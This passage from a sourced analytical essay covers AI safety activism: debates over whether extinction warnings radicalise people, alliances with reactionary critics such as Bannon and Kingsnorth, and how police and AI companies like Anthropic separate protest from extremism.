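Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, believes that warnings of human extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody mentions violence. She told Goldman that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom". Her example is a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive AI smarter than people. According to NonZero Newsletter, Weiss-Blatt read some of Moreno-Gama's posts and concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk.

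In her view, the groups cannot escape responsibility by condemning each attack after it happens. The Kirchner episode was already a warning to them. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that Kirchner thought almost anything he did was justifiable because he believed OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth".

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, has made a similar complaint. He said that some of the talk about AI was not responsible and that such ideas "do have consequences", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI has an obvious interest in quieter critics, and its own chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the same kind of language. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence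 of humanity".

It is unclear what would satisfy Weiss-Blatt. If the groups could meet her standard only by no longer warning of extinction, then she is objecting to their beliefs, and no disavowal of violence could answer her. Mowshowitz points out that people who make this demand seldom discuss whether the warnings are true. If she is objecting instead to the groups' language, they could do more. Mowshowitz thinks PauseAI should take the effects of its language more seriously, and Yudkowsky calls some of his opponents "sociopaths" in the same essay where he asks for calm.

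PauseAI argues that organised movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody to restrain them. Transformer supports this with the example of climate change. Activists have warned for decades that it threatens human survival, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is inexact, since some AI researchers expect a catastrophe within a few years, which leaves less time for peaceful politics.

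Moreno-Gama's case is a poor test of whether taking part in a movement keeps people peaceful, because he found two nonviolent groups but never joined their campaigns. If he is guilty, neither group stopped him, which suggests that a warning or a threatened ban is not enough. Moderators who worry about someone could also talk to that person privately or ask an experienced member to stay in touch, though volunteers cannot do this for everyone who posts something strange.

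The groups also have little influence over people outside their own circles. Transformer reported that while AI safety advocates were condemning the attack, Instagram users were joking about it and asking how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Mowshowitz found those comments the most frightening reaction, and thought they had nothing to do with fear of extinction. He predicts that most worries about AI-related violence over the next several years will also be unrelated to that fear.

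## How have AI safety groups dealt with reactionary critics of technology?

AI safety groups have worked openly with several right-wing critics of technology, usually by asking them to sign the same demand as people on the left. The best-known example is the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The groups ban people who advocate violence but have no comparable rule about reactionary politics. One group started a campaign that supporters of Donald Trump now run.

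A reactionary wants to restore an earlier social order, while a conservative may want only to keep existing institutions or change them slowly. Neither position implies violence. The white supremacists who quoted Kaczynski before committing murder had reactionary aims, but so do some people who go no further than giving up their smartphones.

### Kingsnorth and the Machine

Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and former environmental activist, fits the definition best. His book *Against the Machine* (2025) is about the techno-industrial culture he calls "the Machine", which he traces from the first Industrial Revolution to AI. He thinks it has "choked Western civilisation", is destroying the Earth and is "reshaping us all in its image". When Sayers (2025), in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, suggested to him that his writing starts from a sense of loss and "a yearning to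 get back to something that we had before", Kingsnorth agreed.

This is close to Ellul's picture of technique, and Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, also gives it a religious explanation. *‘Against the Machine’ should be discussed everywhere* (2025) quotes him writing that the West's upheavals have "ultimately spiritual roots". Like Kaczynski, he does not regard the left as a real opponent of the system. *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth* (Gray, 2025) quotes him asking whether the left and global capitalism are both "engines for destroying customary ways of living", with one attacking traditions and the other selling the fragments. But unlike Kaczynski, who mainly resented the loss of autonomy, Kingsnorth grieves for the traditions themselves.

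Kingsnorth's remedy is peaceful. He calls it "reactionary radicalism", according to The Spectator's *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?* The writer Daniel Pinchbeck explains that Kingsnorth wants to restore human-scale cultures and recommends "technological askesis", a disciplined refusal of dehumanising technologies.

Amelink's *Paul Kingsnorth* summarises Kingsnorth's view of AI as one part of a Machine that also includes capitalism and cultural uprooting. A treaty that stopped superintelligence but not the rest of the digital economy would remove the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but most of what Kingsnorth objects to would remain.

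### Bannon and Allen against transhumanism

Steve Bannon and Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's podcast *War Room*, campaign against transhumanism. In Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, Allen defines transhumanism as the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". In *Dark Aeon*, he calls it "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and says he thinks billions of people have already begun the merger by using smartphones. He believes Christians should be especially worried, because transhumanists suggest that human inventions can surpass God's creation.

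In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, Bannon predicts that AI, robotics, gene editing and advanced chips will converge on "enhanced homo sapiens", and he fears that parents will have to decide whether to enhance their children. AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns* also quotes him as saying that AI could "crush the working class".

Bannon and Allen are less clearly reactionary than Kingsnorth. Bannon calls himself a capitalist. As a nationalist he looks back to a lost America, but on this subject he and Allen mostly want to keep human beings as they are, which is conservative in the literal sense.

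The reactionary critics' objection differs from a fear of losing control. Suppose engineers built a superintelligence that always obeyed people and let them switch it off, and it designed a safe brain implant that doubled a child's memory. The engineers would have solved the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, but parents would face the choice Bannon dreads, between accepting the implant and soon seeing their children fall behind at school. All three men have reason to oppose building superintelligence now, but they would disagree about what to do once it was safe.

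### One sentence that both sides could sign

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, is one sentence long and does not mention human enhancement, religion or the family. A note above it lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction, so people could sign for very different reasons.

Besides Bannon, the signatories Hardin lists include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Neither this announcement nor the institute's announcement of a later declaration names Kingsnorth.

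The signatories' views differ widely. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that "to safely advance toward superintelligence" people must learn to design systems that cannot harm anyone. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. If researchers proved that they could build one safely, Bengio might be satisfied, but Moore would still consider it immoral and unnecessary. The disagreement does little harm to the coalition as long as nobody has such a proof.

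### The New Orleans declaration

The institute then tried to get a similar coalition to agree on much more. A meeting took place in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Keep The Future Human*, 2026). Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people came, including church leaders, union representatives, progressives and Trump supporters, and that none of them knew beforehand who else would be there. The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry because they had seen companies dominate such events. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil were among the endorsers of an earlier set of principles that the institute drew up in 2017.

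Allen was surprised by how quickly the guests agreed. Even the least popular position won 94 per cent approval. The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles and the support of 908 people and 313 organisations. Several principles concern loss of control, including one requiring that operators be able to shut down powerful systems promptly. Others would protect children from manipulative chatbots, deny AI legal personhood and stop it from supplanting "family, friendship, faith communities, and local connections".

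In the preamble to its *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Future of Life Institute warns that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Bannon and Allen had been making that complaint for years. But according to the declaration, the institute alone signed the preamble, and the other signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes a stronger version of the complaint from Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

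The technology institute of the American labour federation AFL-CIO also signed, though the federation itself did not. The institute added its own statement about collective bargaining and workers' say over AI, and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

The alliance continued in September 2026, when Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the same event in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported beforehand that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, would join them. Sanders and Bannon both warned of catastrophe, but they disagreed about who should act. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon wanted Trump to use his executive powers because legislation would take too long. The difference is serious because it decides who would control the companies.

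### How Humans First became a conservative group

Two staff members of the Center for AI Safety incorporated a new campaign, Humans First, in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The centre also gave the campaign a loan. Humans First was meant to be nonpartisan, with a coalition on the left led by the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy and one on the right led by Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement. Kremer had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she did not take part in the attack.

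In March, Humans First held a town hall in a New York church. A month later it announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" working for an "America First AI policy", with Kremer in charge. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the joint campaign was a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work" because the left and the right talk and organise differently. Allen, who had helped found the group, left because of the split.

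The conservative version soon made a demand that many AI safety researchers would support. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a letter in May asking him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Trump eventually signed a weaker oversight order, which Kremer claimed as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. Nobody outside the White House can be sure how much the letter influenced the order.

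### The case for a wide coalition

People who favour these alliances argue that the danger is too urgent to wait until allies agree on everything else. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute kept hearing in New Orleans that nobody would "have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if AI went wrong. This argument is hard to answer for someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, because they can postpone a dispute over taxes or immigration but cannot undo extinction.

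There is also a practical argument for working with conservatives. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. But Republicans control the White House and both houses of Congress, and Trump's technology advisers have mostly favoured light regulation. Conservatives who oppose that policy may persuade the administration where Bengio cannot. Randi Weingarten, who leads a large teachers' union, thinks a union acting alone can put only limited pressure on lawmakers, and an alliance of unions and churches would make lawmakers more nervous.

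### Capture, credibility and respectability

Humans First is the best evidence for the fear of partisan capture. The Center for AI Safety helped create a cross-party campaign, but within months the name, the new staff and the publicity belonged to one political side. The organisers planned a separate group for the left, but McCoy departed while they were still setting it up.

The change did not even win over much of the right. David Sacks, then one of the White House's main AI advisers, had already called Humans First "a censorship power play" during the New York meeting, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets disavowed the group and that critics accused it of being "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile conservative account,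 charges that effective altruists did not create Bannon's and Beck's views but "harvested them". A foundation linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, has given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million and is the main funder of Transformer.

The charge that Humans First is an astroturf group is partly right, because an AI safety organisation started it and Kremer will not disclose the size of the organisation's loan, which Humans First has not yet repaid. But when Humans First joined a protest against a data centre in New Jersey in July, local residents had organised it, and most of those interviewed knew little about the group beyond its name.

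Scientists' trust may also be at risk. The call to ban superintelligence depends on "broad scientific consensus", and researchers may be less willing to state their views on the danger if doing so looks partisan. So far, Bannon's involvement does not seem to have deterred the most prominent signatories. Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell both endorsed the March declaration after Bannon's name had appeared with theirs on the October statement. But they are unusually secure and were already committed, so their example is a poor guide to what a young researcher would do.

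The remaining worry is that the alliances make the reactionaries' other aims respectable. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, transcribed a speech in which Bannon said that the real target of the "Great Replacement" is "homo sapiens". White nationalists use "Great Replacement" for a supposed plot to replace white people with immigrants, and Bannon applied it to the replacement of ordinary humans by enhanced ones. Listeners drawn by the warning about AI may become more sympathetic to the original conspiracy theory. In New Jersey, some progressives with a similar fear wrote to the organiser to ask whether Humans First also stood for white nationalism.

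After the New York meeting, Spitfire News reported that nearly everyone there had said they were worried about mass surveillance. Yet the group was supporting a Florida bill on children's use of chatbots, and the bill would probably require adults to prove their age with identity documents. The reporter also pointed out that Republican officials would enforce many of the laws that the left was helping to pass.

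### The transhumanist past

Several founders of the AI safety community were transhumanists, which gives religious and conservative critics their own reason for unease. According to New Statesman (2025), Yudkowsky wrote "Coding a Transhuman AI" as a young man and then founded the Singularity Institute to build such a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares still think humanity should build superintelligence someday. Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but Kingsnorth might see success in a peaceful civilisation that stopped developing.

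In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman makes an academic version of the accusation, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and arguing that its leaders made transhumanism acceptable by talking about safety instead of promising wonders. She is right about the shared history, but Yudkowsky and Soares state their transhumanist hopes openly. They are also asking governments to ban superintelligence, the invention transhumanists have most looked forward to, with no set date for lifting the ban.

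The distrust is mutual. Allen has never believed that AI will lead to the collective ruin predicted by the people he calls "doomers". He thought their warnings might be exaggerated but were compelling enough to build a social movement on. AI safety groups that work with an ally like this have to accept that he may repeat their claims without believing them.

### How clear is the distance?

AI safety groups are far less strict about reactionary politics than about violence. PauseAI forbids all its volunteers to use violence, whatever the cause. The Future of Life Institute balances its signatories politically, pairing Bannon with Susan Rice and the Congress of Christian Leaders with the Progressive Democrats of America. This keeps the institute from looking partisan, but it does not show which political aims the institute would refuse to be associated with.

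Stricter separation from reactionary critics would sometimes be a mistake. Their opinions are lawful, and a ban on superintelligence would need their support to survive a change of government. The October statement handles this well because Bannon and Bengio both accept a single sentence, which anyone can read. The March declaration is a harder case. The institute adopted some of its allies' language about altering humanity, though many people on the left also want to protect families from manipulative chatbots.

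The Center for AI Safety's position is the least clear. Its policy lead, speaking for himself, said Humans First was aligned with the centre's mission, and the centre did not answer Transformer's questions. It could remove much of the doubt by publishing the terms of the loan and saying which parts of an "America First AI policy" it supports.

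## How do governments and companies tell protest from extremism?

American agencies officially treat opposition to a technology as protest, however fierce, unless it involves using or planning unlawful force. In practice the distinction is less clear. Police analysts in Philadelphia treated disruptive protest against data centres as a warning sign, and the AI company Anthropic lists activism among the threats its security staff track. Some people who threaten AI companies may well be dangerous, but there is little evidence that watching critics in general is a good way to find them.

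### The American label

WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, the agencies have noticed the backlash against AI and turned their attention to "anti-technology extremists". Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes such extremism as a new category of domestic threat, which officials link to public anger over AI, data centres and lost jobs.

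Researchers such as Lubrano also use the term "anti-technology extremism". It is useful as long as it refers to violence, because trade unions and residents' groups are angry about the same things. The FBI and Homeland Security define a domestic violent extremist as someone who pursues political or social goals at least partly through unlawful force or violence, without direction from a foreign group. They say that activism and strong rhetoric alone may not count as violent extremism and may be protected by the constitution.

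The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, did not keep to that distinction. In December 2025 it sent other agencies a bulletin about AI data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) made the bulletin public the following June. The centre's analysts thought extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" data centres in the region. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of the risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so the phrase literally describes lawful protest.

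The analysts' examples varied widely in seriousness. Some internet users had talked about burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives, which police have good reason to look into. Others had mentioned the fictional movement against robots in the novel *Dune*, or posted a meme on Facebook. The analysts admitted knowing of no specific plans to attack a data centre near Philadelphia. They had "medium confidence" in the threat, based on news articles, one journal article and Homeland Security reports from public sources, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026).

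A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, would not discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring had continued. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful activity as criminal. That claim is hard to reconcile with the word "indicator", because officers given a list of indicators will look for them. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, called the bulletin another effort to "demonize community opposition".

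The analysts' forecast was partly right. Within months, someone had shot at a councillor's home in Indianapolis and someone had firebombed Sam Altman's home. But the analysts had expected extremists to try to disable data centres, and a warning about buildings near Philadelphia would have done little to help police protect either man.

Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised for a similar mistake in 2010. The state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for alarming reports on activist groups, including opponents of fracking.

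Other democracies define terrorism differently. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 counts serious damage to property as terrorism if its purpose is to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political cause. That could cover someone who burned down an empty data centre. Australia's definition also includes serious property damage, but it exempts protest, dissent and strikes unless the people involved intend to kill or seriously injure someone, endanger life or create a serious risk to public safety. Because the Australian test depends on intention, it is awkward to apply to a group like Vulkangruppe, which said it had not foreseen the consequences of the Berlin blackout.

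The authorities' openness matters too. German domestic intelligence agencies publish annual reports that name many of the groups they watch, and a group can challenge its entry in court. People in Philadelphia learned about the bulletin only because journalists obtained it.

### Critical infrastructure

AI companies may soon work more closely with federal police. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups have spent months asking the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a category that includes dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. Companies and federal agencies could then share more information, including about American citizens. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the designation, arguing that almost every other critical sector now uses AI.

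Boguslaw's unnamed sources think the designation would mainly increase surveillance of AI's critics. The advocacy group's reason for it is still serious, since an attack on computers that hospitals depend on could kill people. But the designation could also lead to harsher penalties for protesters. After the oil pipeline protests of the 2010s, more than a dozen American states raised the penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure, and a federal decision might encourage them to add AI companies' buildings.

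### What AI companies do

Anthropic spent $2.75 million in 2025 on protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Lin reported in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (2026). It spent another $1.29 million on his sister Daniela, the company's president. Protecting Dario Amodei cost more than four times his salary, but less than an eighth of what Meta spent on guarding Mark Zuckerberg. Large technology companies protect famous executives anyway, so these sums are a poor measure of the danger from AI's opponents.

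Lin describes four threats against Anthropic in 2026. In April a man followed an employee into its San Francisco lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". That month, a man who had applied for a job under a false identity allegedly threatened to harm employees' children because he believed the company had stolen his work. In June a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. In August a user allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights".

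At least two of these men had a private grudge, so a count of threats against AI companies can include people who are not anti-technology extremists. The same caution applies to an estimate from Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. That period includes the April attacks, which set off a lot of angry talk online, and firms like Liferaft benefit when companies worry about threats.

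In September, Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He relied partly on a podcast interview with Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre. Ellison described an executive's trip during which Samdesk, which sells risk alerts, gave Anthropic about an hour's warning that a protest would start early. Security staff planned a new route for the executive and used a service entrance at the hotel. Boguslaw also found a job advertisement for a specialist to investigate threats such as terrorism, crime and "activism".

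Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, after the science fiction idea of arresting people before they offend. Anthropic does not use that term, but its security program manager said on the podcast that the goal was "predictive and preventative" work. The company did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. It had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks concerning behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous.

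Another Anthropic job advertisement, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, gives a little more detail. One team assesses individuals and groups who may pose a risk to the company's people. The new hire would instead follow broad threats to the organisation, which also include "activism", along with terrorism, crime and hostile states.

This is good evidence that Anthropic watches for protests and keeps track of people it finds worrying, but not that it keeps files on peaceful activists. Routing an executive around a demonstration does not violate anyone's rights. The list of threats is harder to defend, because it does not distinguish activists who hold a vigil from those who break in.

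Anthropic banned the user who wrote the rifle message and called the police, but according to Boguslaw it cited an internal policy and refused to show officers what he had written. The man later said he had been joking. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, had some sympathy for the company, because it could face heavy liability if it kept quiet and a crime followed. But he also expected AI companies to face more pressure to report people who were not dangerous as the companies became more hated. Withholding the messages makes such mistakes harder to correct, since the police must either trust the company's interpretation or try to get a court order.

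### Testing a fairer line

A fair line between protest and extremism would depend on what people do and intend, not on how much they dislike AI. Serious threats, planning, and the choice of particular people as targets are especially relevant signs. Neither planning nor targeting is enough on its own, because every march needs planning and every campaign against a councillor's vote targets a person. A serious threat is enough to justify an investigation, but many attackers never make a threat. In a 1990s study for the Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people in the United States who had attacked public figures or come close to doing so. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police.

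| | Threat? | Planning? | Aimed at particular people? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post saying it is time to act | No | No sign of any | No | A moderator asks what the writer means |
| A blockade of an office door | No | Yes, but of a sit-in | No | Ordinary arrest and trial |
| A note threatening an official at home | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | An immediate police investigation |

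The forum post is the hardest case, because Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, wrote one. His message that it was "time to actually act" contains no threat, plan or target, and a rule strict enough to cover it would also cover a great many people who only wanted to march. A fair rule would not have applied to him at that point, but it would have applied later, when he allegedly carried a document listing executives' names and addresses and, according to Fortune (2026), travelled from Texas to San Francisco. His reported remark to podcast hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" was already different from the post because it referred to a murder and to a kind of victim, and police could reasonably have visited him about it.

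When Stop AI's members padlocked OpenAI's door in February 2025, they deliberately broke the law and inconvenienced many people, but they did not threaten to hurt anyone. Ordinary criminal law was enough to deal with them, as Wynd Kaufmyn's conviction showed. Even if locking the door put people in danger, prosecutors can charge protesters for that without calling them extremists.

Sam Kirchner alarmed his own group when he allegedly hit a colleague and gave up on nonviolence. Those are much better warning signs than his earlier participation in these blockades, which a supporter of monitoring could cite as a reason to watch protesters.

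The meaning of a note to an official depends heavily on its context. Suppose a councillor receives an unsigned note that reads, "Vote for the data centre and you'll regret it." It probably means that he will lose his seat if it comes in the town hall's post. If someone leaves it on his doormat at midnight, it also shows that the writer knows where he lives. "No Data Centers" would be harmless on a lawn sign, but investigators reportedly found those words at Ron Gibson's house after the shooting.

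American courts also consider context. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a young man who had told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court considered this political exaggeration, partly because the remark was conditional and the crowd had laughed. The message to Claude was more worrying because the user claimed that he already had the rifle. Police can question someone before they have enough evidence for a conviction, so they should investigate both that message and the note on the doormat.

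The Berlin blackout exposes a gap in these criteria. The saboteurs did not target anyone, yet they endangered people in care homes. The third sign should therefore include any act likely to put lives at risk, even if its target is a cable.

### Does monitoring prevent violence or add to it?

The case for early monitoring is that attackers often reveal their plans to someone other than the victim. Fein and Vossekuil found that many had told friends or relatives what they were thinking or had written it down. Police who wait for an explicit threat may therefore act too late. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Boguslaw, reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. That suggests the tracking identifies some of the right people, but nobody can judge its accuracy without knowing how many others the company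 tracked who never did anything.

Fusion centres have a less encouraging record. A Senate subcommittee's review of 13 months of their reports, published in 2012, found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat and could not identify one that had helped to stop an active plot. The centres may have improved since, but the Philadelphia bulletin gives some reason to doubt it.

In an interview with Hedges (2026), *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, Boguslaw argues that the security agencies need to manufacture new categories of terrorism to sustain themselves. Agencies do have an interest in finding new threats, but that does not show that a particular threat is invented, and after April 2026 they had reason to worry about violence over AI.

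In a more careful criticism, Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warn that treating the dispute over AI as a security threat can close peaceful channels and so increase the danger. If residents think that opposing a data centre will put them in a police file, some will stay away from public meetings. Politicians may also avoid groups that the police have linked to extremism. The people who remain angry then have fewer lawful ways to be heard and are more likely to believe that lawful complaint is useless, which is the belief that worries Veilleux-Lepage most.

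The best evidence for this argument comes from measures much harsher than reading people's Facebook posts. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte studied six British actions against terrorism in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992, including a curfew and imprisonment without trial. They found more support for a backlash than for deterrence, and only one action, a large military operation in 1972, clearly reduced attacks. There is no known case in which monitoring drove an opponent of AI to violence.

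Monitoring has another drawback, whichever theory of radicalisation is right. Some of the most useful warnings so far have come from protesters, as when Stop AI reported Kirchner. Activists will be slower to give such warnings if they expect the police to treat them as suspects too.

Police and companies could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many of AI's critics they track, how many they investigate or report, and how many of those turn out to have a weapon or a plan for violence. If nearly all proved harmless, the case for watching so many people would be very weak.
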